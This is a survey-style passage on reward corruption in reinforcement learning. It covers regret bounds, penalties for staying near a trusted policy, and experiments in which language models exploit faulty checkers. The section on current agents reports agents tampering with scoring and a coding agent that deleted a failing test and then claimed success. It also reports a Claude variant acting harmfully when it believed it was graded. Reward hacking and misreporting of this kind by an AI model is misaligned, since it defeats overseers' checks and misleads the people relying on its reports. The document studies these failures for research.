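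Wei and colleagues define the corruption in an episode as the largest error in any state and action, including those the agent never visits. A shower that always short-circuits the sensor therefore adds the maximum amount in every episode, so C equals T and the bound exceeds the worst possible regret. One permanently faulty state among a million counts as more corruption than a failure of every sensor on one day in a thousand. Counting only the errors the agent encounters would not help, because an agent drawn to the shower encounters one at every step.

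Later work has extended the additive bound to other settings. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and gives the optimal regret as d√T + dC when rewards are a linear function of d known features. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an agent that learns from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped, and maximises its average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The corruption term in the regret grows with C/α and the ordinary term with 1/√α. Considering only the worst tenth of outcomes, rather than all of them, therefore multiplies the corruption term by ten and the ordinary term by about three.

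An adversary who sees each action before corrupting its reward is more dangerous. Some algorithms estimate an action's value by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If the probability is 1%, each unit of corruption shifts the estimate by 100. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that the adversary can leave most rewards uncorrupted and use its budget on actions the algorithm rarely chooses. The paper gives an algorithm that withstands this but has to know C.

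*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of order U + √(UC), where U depends on the task and grows only slowly with time. Regret in true reward has to grow in proportion to C. For large C the bound falls below this limit, so it must measure something else. Wei and colleagues make a similar remark about an earlier bound of this shape, which used a different definition of regret.

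In practice, errors may never stop. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) allows an adversary to replace a fraction ε of all rewards, less than half, with any numbers. Its version of Q-learning estimates each reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme readings, and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulates. After T samples, the error in the Q-values is of order 1/√T + √ε.

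More data removes only the first term, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid the second. This is because true rewards can be extreme as long as their variance is bounded, so an adversary can fake or hide extreme rewards. With ε = 0.01, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives once in a hundred tries adds 0.1, which is √ε, to the average.

This model also excludes the shower case. The adversary gains control of each reading independently at random, so most readings in every state are correct.

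### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers often have a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of how people drive or a language model before reward training, and can look for improvements that stay close to it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the observed and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that such a policy visits. Elsewhere the observed reward may be arbitrarily wrong.

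They measure distance by where a policy spends its time. Let μ₀ be the share of (discounted) time that the trusted policy spends on each pair of state and action, and μ the same for the new policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

Let g be the gain in observed reward over the trusted policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. With the true gain expressed in the same way, the theorem is

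true gain ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

In the proof, Z̃ and Z are the observed and true rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the trusted policy. The part of the observed reward that is uncorrelated with the true one, Z̃ − rZ, has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The new policy's average of Z̃ − rZ is therefore at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

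Suppose the house robot's trusted policy spends one step in a thousand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1 but the true reward is 0. The sensor is right on all other steps, half of which earn 1 and half 0. The observed and true rewards then have a correlation of 0.998. One new policy spends all its time on the steps that truly earn 1, and another stays in the shower.

| | Productive cleaning | Staying in the shower |
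|---|---|---|
| Observed gain, g | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance, √χ² | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| Lower bound on true gain | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| Actual true gain | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The two policies differ in distance but not in observed reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise the observed reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². With this penalty, the robot in the example would clean.

The bound is positive only if g exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², and the same inequality limits g to at most √χ². With r = 0.5, a new policy needs more than about 87% of the largest observed gain possible at its distance from the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any r below 1, there are tasks where no policy meets this condition even though some policy improves both rewards. The agent can always stay with the trusted policy, for which the bound is zero, so the method prevents harm more reliably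 than it produces improvement. The method also rules out anything the trusted policy never does, however useful.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation and train against it. In the units used above, their bound is

true gain ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

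This bound is tighter than the earlier one. If r = 0.8 and both g and √χ² are 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.8, while the earlier bound guarantees 0.5. But the two bounds become positive at the same point, so they certify the same policies as improvements. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than with the earlier method.

Both methods require r, which a designer cannot calculate without the true reward. The designer can estimate r by having people carefully evaluate a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour, but that sample may contain few of the rare states that matter most. A thousand steps of the robot's behaviour would include one step in the shower on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none and therefore show a perfect correlation.

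### Closeness in actions and closeness in outcomes

Language-model training usually penalises a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from a trusted policy. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this is equivalent to comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In longer tasks, small changes in action can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin pump whose observed reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted one in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to give a general lower bound on true reward.

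They compared the penalties in five simulations. In the traffic task, the observed reward was average speed and the true reward was commuting time. An agent trained without a penalty stopped cars on the slip road to keep the motorway flowing freely. In the pandemic task, the observed reward left out political costs. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one for the observed reward. In the tomato grid, the agent could make every plant look watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher is better.

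| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Observed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as above | 9.17 |
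| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the observed reward alone. Only the penalty on time spent improved glucose control, achieving 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved 11%. These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the strength of each was chosen to give the best true reward, which a designer could not do.

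### When a KL penalty fails

The usual penalty for language models is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

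Suppose that the original model's answers have an observed reward above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 1,000, that is one answer in a billion. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average observed reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.15. If t is a million and the new policy gives such answers once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003. A policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high average observed reward while staying almost identical to the original. If the extreme rewards are errors, its true reward is almost unchanged.

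This does not work with an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t) and the logarithm of its inverse is t. Giving answers above t a probability of 10/t produces a divergence of about (10/t) × t = 10, however large t is.

The chi-squared penalty also prevents this, since χ² is about 100,000 in the first case and about 100 million in the second. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore still holds when rewards are heavy-tailed, provided their variance is finite.

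Randomisation offers less protection. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that, like a quantiliser, picks at random among all answers whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the chosen answers falls back to the original model's as the threshold rises. This happens because errors are what lift answers above a very high threshold.

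When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimising the observed reward under a KL penalty also raises the true reward. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(U/β), where U is the observed reward. If U is the true reward V plus an error X, this factor equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). The e^(V/β) term shifts probability towards answers with high V, and the e^(X/β) term does not affect the distribution of V because X and V are independent. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises it without limit.

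Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. A direct search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out rare extremes.

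If the errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimising a reward model would never lower the true reward. But Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that it does, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true reward. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do harm. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers and scores all others accurately. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores brings the true reward back to average.

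Staying close to the trusted policy cannot help when the error is already common under that policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small set of possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31 before any optimisation. With one flawed reward, letting the policy move further from its starting point first raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. With another, whose flaw lies close to the starting policy, the true reward falls from the outset. Even a tightly limited method ends with a true reward of 0.04 and an observed reward of 0.87.

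*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the trusted policy as a mentor that can take over from the agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore believes it has little to gain from an untried scheme and could lose a lot. When the value it predicts falls below a threshold, the mentor takes control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average regret relative to its best mentor tends to zero. They also prove that if a sufficiently simple program can recognise an event, the agent's own policy will not trigger that event before a mentor has. Standing in the shower might be such an event. The robot would then stay out until a mentor had gone in, but the guarantee would no longer apply after that.

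## What happens when a model can exploit a faulty checker

A checker that accepts every answer containing a particular word is much like the house robot's shower. A language model can include that word in any answer and earn the maximum reward, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have trained models with such checkers, and the results are often far worse than when the checker's errors are random.

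### One sum, several kinds of error

If the checker's errors are random, a model asked to compute 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 can improve its chances of reward only by giving the correct answer, 79.637.

A checker that rejects the correct answer 79.637 when it appears in a certain mathematical format makes a systematic error, a false negative that the model can learn to avoid. A checker that accepts anything within 10% of the right answer also makes a systematic error, since it accepts 75. The model can exploit this error because rough arithmetic is easier than exact arithmetic. It can also exploit a checker that accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly". A checker that accepts wrong answers only if their length falls within a narrow range is harder to exploit, because the model has to hit that range.

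In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built each of these faults into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. A program can generate such sums without limit, so the models never saw the same one twice, and the experimenters always knew both the true and the observed reward. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 sums and four answers per sum. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 new sums.

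| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

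Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning, but that the model ends up close to the clean result. This understates the loss for OLMo, whose 80.0% is 13.5 points below the clean run. With the format fault, the models first dropped the format and then learned normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

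The 10% tolerance and the word "Certainly" both led to a plateau. With the tolerance, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all the scores in a group were equal and the model had little left to learn from. The plateau may also reflect less learning than it appears to, because the untrained Qwen model gets 20.6% of sums right at the sampling temperature used in training but 53.3% when it samples less randomly.

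The word "python" caused a collapse. The models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, for example −33.054 for the sum above, rather than just adding the word to a normal solution. The same pattern of plateaus and collapse appeared across three random seeds and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

### Why the error rate before training is a poor guide

A simplified calculation shows how an error that is rare at first can become common during training. Suppose answers with the trigger word always score 1, and answers without it are right with probability a. The trigger then adds 1 − a to the average score, however often the answers containing it are wrong. Training makes the trigger more common unless a gets close to 1 first. Once every answer contains the trigger, the checker accepts right and wrong answers alike, so J is zero. Accuracy then stays at about the level that answers with the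 trigger had reached.

J depends on the model's current answers, so it can change during training. If one in eight wrong answers contains the trigger before training, p_FP is 0.125 and J is 0.875, which would be excellent for a checker with random errors.

Egashira and colleagues find that the outcome depends mainly on how common the trigger is at the start and on what they call its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker:

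C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × Σ A*(y),

where S_t is the set of answers y that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage computed from true scores. If the model gets 20% of sums right overall and 30% when its answer contains the trigger, C(t) is roughly (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.25.

They then made about 60 three-word phrases into triggers, one per training run. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
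|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "to the result" appears in careful addition ("add 740.756 to the result"), so rewarding it encourages a useful habit. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for using it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Before training, J was close to 0.9 for both phrases. OLMo reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, even though that checker's J was only 0.5.

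"Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer, and the model learned to add correctly without it. Even a designer who knew a phrase's conditional advantage and starting frequency would struggle to predict the result, because training was near-perfect with a phrase that started at 6% and collapsed with one that started at 13%. Each phrase had only one run, of at most 300 steps.

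A checker that makes fewer errors can even lead to worse results. Egashira and colleagues found that models did worse, especially OLMo, when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models towards systematically high or low answers.

The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that fault did no harm. But a checker that accepted near misses, which had only held back the other models, made this one collapse at most settings.

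A checker error is less dangerous when it occurs only some of the time. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit it. The calculation above suggests that this is because such answers score about 0.5 on average, so using the trigger no longer raises the reward once the model gets more than half of its sums right without it. When the checker accepted these answers 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

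### Wrong reference answers

A checker that works correctly can also give wrong rewards if the reference answer is wrong. Shao and colleagues had reported that training on wrong reference answers came within 5% of training on right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original check had missed an equivalent form.

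They removed 16.4% of the data set using manual checks, GPT-5 Pro and a second model acting as judge. This left 12,769 problems whose reference answers were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had made. They trained the same model on mixtures of right and wrong references. With 10% wrong references, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with none. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong references and reached 9.8 points at 100%. Training entirely on wrong references was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box.

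Two of the benchmarks appeared after the model's release, so memorised answers cannot explain the whole pattern. The model trained only on wrong references solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both were allowed several attempts.

Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms with half of the references wrong. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which did not help even with the true error rate.

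This happens because the errors differ between questions. On a question with a wrong reference, the checker rejects every right answer, so p_FN is 1. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match the reference, p_FP is 0.3 and J is −0.3. On a question with a right reference, J is 1. If half the references are wrong, the model learns the right answer to half the questions and a wrong answer to the other half. The average J is 0.35, and if the errors were random, that value would mean slower progress on every question.

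With p_FN = 0.5, the forward correction assigns 0.5 to every accepted answer and −0.5 to every rejected one, so it still rewards answers that match a wrong reference. Any correction that uses only average error rates has this problem, because it cannot identify the questions with wrong references.

Gupta and Joshi classify these wrong references as errors that the model cannot exploit. That is debatable because the model already tended to make those mistakes, so its average reward was 149% higher with wrong references than with correct ones.

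Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### How checkers err in practice

Answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. In the work that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that these rules accept are right, but the rules recognise only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they recognise 35% to 58%. Small software choices can greatly change how many right answers are accepted. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers. Checkers sometimes accept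 wrong answers too. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

Tests for computer programs tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected, although on inspection only about half of those accepted samples were wrong. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. A language model wrote replacement tests, but 61.9% of them were too strict and rejected the correct fix.

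Language models used as judges usually accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The AceMath reward model described earlier is an exception, with far more false negatives than false positives.

Many judges also approve short, generic text that contains no answer. Average false-positive rates for such text ranged from 6.0% to 80.6% across four judges, and larger judges did not reliably have lower rates. Models learn to exploit these weaknesses during training. In one experiment, one stock phrase came to make up 94% of a model's outputs. In another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

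A checker's error rates can change as the model improves. Without reference answers, one judge correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. That comparison did not involve training. More direct evidence comes from training with a weak judge that scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria this judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a strong judge showed no such trend.

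With the original MBPP tests, however, false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The observed reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed. The model apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### How far the remedies go

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten and the faulty one on the rest. This turned most plateaus into delays but only slowed the collapse with "python". Preventing that collapse took a perfect checker on every second step.

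In most cases the models kept using the trigger anyway. Once every answer contains it, the faulty checker gives all answers the same score, so the steps that use this checker have no effect and the model learns only from the trusted steps. But with "python", using the trigger usually means getting the sum wrong. The two checkers then reward different answers, and one trusted step in ten is too few to outweigh the faulty ones.

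Repairing the checker addresses the cause of the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that, for MBPP, they could predict where weak tests would reward wrong code by looking at 16 sample programs per task. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. When reference answers were wrong, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

Judges can also learn to reject the text that fools them. After researchers fine-tuned one judge on known examples, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses that had occurred across two data sets recurred. But a new search found text that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the protection may last only until a model finds such text.

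In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat, such as by skipping a verification step or tampering with the evaluation code. According to Gupta and Joshi, making the graders harder to manipulate cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The tests used finished models, so they do not show whether a model in training would have found another way to cheat.

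Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies against only one kind of error. Nobody has tested the gradient corrections from the earlier section against an exploitable false positive, and they would probably work poorly, because J reaches zero once the model always uses the trigger. Only seven studies tested any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. The range of models is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

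### Cheating by current agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs every variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The figure below for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker, and the others come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

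| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that such cheating is "often learned in training", when a model earns reward for passing a check without doing the task. The experiments above make this plausible, but the rates are not enough to confirm it for any particular model. A low rate might mean that the developer used accurate checkers, or used faulty ones and later trained the model not to cheat. The causes of individual incidents are also unclear. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a large file that another team was using. It may have learned this from a checker that measured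 only free space, or it may just have been careless.

In a more direct test at Anthropic, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere. When the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible, it would do harmful things that it otherwise refused to do. Faulty rewards can therefore cause cheating that a test may miss if its scenarios do not look like graded tasks.

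Measurements of cheating also depend on fallible checkers. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect their use. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to monitor its own evaluations for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases.

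Cheating rates in test scenarios are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one of these sessions, the agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

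## Acting on a belief about the environment

A house robot that trained only on dry floors will misjudge what its actions do on wet tiles. One remedy is to train it on many kinds of floor and let it work out which kind it is on from how its wheels slip. The robot starts with a prior over the possible environments and updates this belief as it acts.

The simplest way to use a belief is to pick the most probable environment and act as if it were the true one. This ignores how unsure the agent is and what it could still find out. A Bayes-optimal policy accounts for both, and no other policy has a higher expected return if the environment is drawn from the prior.

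### The belief as part of the state

Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, imagine someone who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants as many heads as possible. In a smaller version that is easy to solve, one coin lands heads 60% of the time, while the other could have any bias, all equally likely. The unknown coin's first flip has a 50% chance of heads. After h heads in n flips, its next flip has a chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads.

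With two flips, the unknown coin is a bad choice. If it lands heads, its chance rises to 2/3 and it is worth flipping again. If it lands tails, its chance falls to 1/3 and the known coin is better. The expected number of heads is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.133, compared with 1.2 from flipping the known coin twice. With more flips, the comparison changes:

| Flips | Known coin every time | Unknown coin first, then the better choice |
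|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

With four flips, the unknown coin is the better first choice, even though it is less likely to land heads. What the agent learns from the first flip is more useful when more flips remain.

An agent that acts on its average estimates would compare 0.6 with 0.5 and never try the unknown coin. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 warning that if a very good policy looks bad at first, such an agent may never gather the information it needs to recognise it.

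The solution is to treat the belief as part of the state. Duff and Barto trace this idea to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, developed ways to approximate the best policy for the resulting problem, which he called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. With φ for the latent parameters and b(φ) for their probability under the current belief, the value equation is

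V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, b, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′, and the belief supplies the averages:

R(s, b, a) = Σ b(φ) R(s, φ, a)

P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(φ) P(s′ | s, φ, a)

This is the Bellman equation with the pair (s, b) in place of s. Once the agent has seen s′, Bayes' rule determines the new belief b′, so the sum does not need to run over beliefs as well. (If the agent also learns from the rewards it receives, the sum has to include the possible rewards.)

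The b′ on the right-hand side gives information its value. An action with a negative immediate reward that leaves the world unchanged can still be worthwhile if it leads to a belief from which the agent can collect more reward. The agent needs no separate reward for exploring, and it explores only as far as this raises its expected return.

If the environment has finitely many states, the agent can store its belief as a table of counts, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes. For each state and action, the agent counts how often each next state has followed and adds a starting count that represents the prior. The predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total for that state and action, as in the coin example above.

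The equation is very hard to solve. In an environment with two states and two actions, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four, so planning twenty steps ahead involves about 1.1 trillion histories. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the solution is also optimal only relative to the prior.

### The Tiger problem

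Kaelbling and colleagues devised a small problem in 1998 that shows how the belief affects the choice of action. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the other door gives +10, and listening gives −1. In the usual version, listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

Before listening, the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5. If it opens one, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds from the left, Bayes' rule gives

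0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.97,

and the expected reward is about 9.7 − 3.0 = +6.7.

| Sounds from the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Hearing one sound from each side returns the belief to 0.5. Opening a door breaks even when the probability that it is the correct door is 100/110, or about 0.91.

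In the usual version, the game restarts after each opening, with the tiger behind a random door. With γ = 0.95, the best rule is to listen until one side has two more sounds than the other, then open the door on the other side. The value equation gives an expected return of 19.4 at a belief of 0.5, 21.4 at 0.85 and 25.1 at 0.97. The first listen gives a reward of −1 and leads to a belief of 0.85, so it is worth −1 + 0.95 × 21.4 = 19.4. If the state did not include the belief, listening would still give a reward of −1 but would leave the state unchanged.

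An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so listening is the wrong action in each of the two possible environments. It is still the right action for an agent that does not know which environment it is in.

### Bayesian Policy Optimization

Lee and colleagues do not try to solve the value equation. They train a neural network to choose an action from the state and the belief, in five steps:

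1. Draw an environment from the prior, such as a simulated robot with particular leg lengths.
2. Run the current policy in that environment. The policy receives the belief but not the true parameters.
3. After each action, update the belief with a Bayes filter, a program that applies Bayes' rule to each new observation.
4. Pass the state and the new belief through two separate networks, called encoders. Each produces a summary of the same size, and a third network turns the two summaries into probabilities for the next action.
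5. After a batch of episodes, improve all three networks together with a policy-gradient method. Lee and colleagues use TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

For fixed latent parameters, the filter multiplies the probability of each candidate environment by how well that environment predicted what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

b′(φ) = b(φ) P(s′ | s, φ, a) / Σ b(φᵢ) P(s′ | s, φᵢ, a)

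An ordinary policy-gradient method works here because the state and belief together contain everything relevant from the past. Each simulated episode follows a single sequence of beliefs, so the method avoids the enormous tree of possible histories. But the designer needs a simulator for every candidate environment.

The method also assumes that the simulator's reward function is correct. If the simulator rewards the house robot for standing in the shower, training will teach it to stand there on every kind of floor.

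### The cost of discretisation

A parameter such as leg length can take any value in a range, so Lee and colleagues divide the range into K values and assign a probability to each. With d parameters, this gives K^d combinations. At five values each, two leg lengths give 25 candidate environments, but ten parameters would give 9.8 million. The filter must make a prediction for every candidate at every step.

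They tested the effect of K on the Chain problem, which has five states in a row. One action moves the agent up the row and gives a reward of 10 each time the agent takes it in the last state. The other sends the agent back to the start and gives a reward of 2. With some probability, the agent "slips" and the opposite action happens. In their version, the slip probability is redrawn from between 0 and 1 for each 100-step episode. If it is above 0.5, the agent should choose the action for going back in order to move up.

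| Candidate slip probabilities | BPO | BPO without encoders | Best single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 260.1 | 268.9 | 242.0 |
| 10 | 374.0 | 355.2 | 378.2 |
| 1,000 | 360.1 | 231.6 | 342.4 |

BPO stands for Bayesian Policy Optimization. The last column is for UP-MLE, which gives the policy the most likely slip probability instead of the whole belief.

For comparison, simple calculations give an average of 365 for an agent that knows the slip probability and always chooses the action more likely to move it up, and 260 for one that ignores the slip probability and always chooses the same action. With ten candidates, BPO does about as well as the agent that knows the slip probability, and the few points above 365 are probably luck. Two older Bayesian solvers, BEETLE and Perseus, score 365.0 and 366.1.

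With three candidates, BPO apparently learns nothing useful about the slip probability. This is probably because evenly spaced candidates would be 0, 0.5 and 1. The first slip rules out 0 and the first success rules out 1, which leaves 0.5, where the two actions are equivalent. A coarse grid can therefore make the agent certain of a value that doesn't help it choose an action.

A very fine grid causes a different problem. With 1,000 candidates, the belief is a list of 1,000 numbers next to a very small description of the state. The score falls to 231.6 without separate encoders, but only slightly with them.

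### Where the whole belief helps

Lee and colleagues compared BPO with UP-MLE and with EPOpt, which concentrates training on the environments where the agent does worst and keeps no belief. For the simulated robots, they also compared it with a policy trained with TRPO on a single robot with average dimensions.

| Task | BPO | Best single estimate (UP-MLE) | EPOpt | Average robot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
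| Tiger | 17.9 | −9.8 | −19.9 | – |
| LightDark | −166.7 | −745.9 | −1,891.2 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 115.6 | 108.9 | 107.0 | 64.3 |
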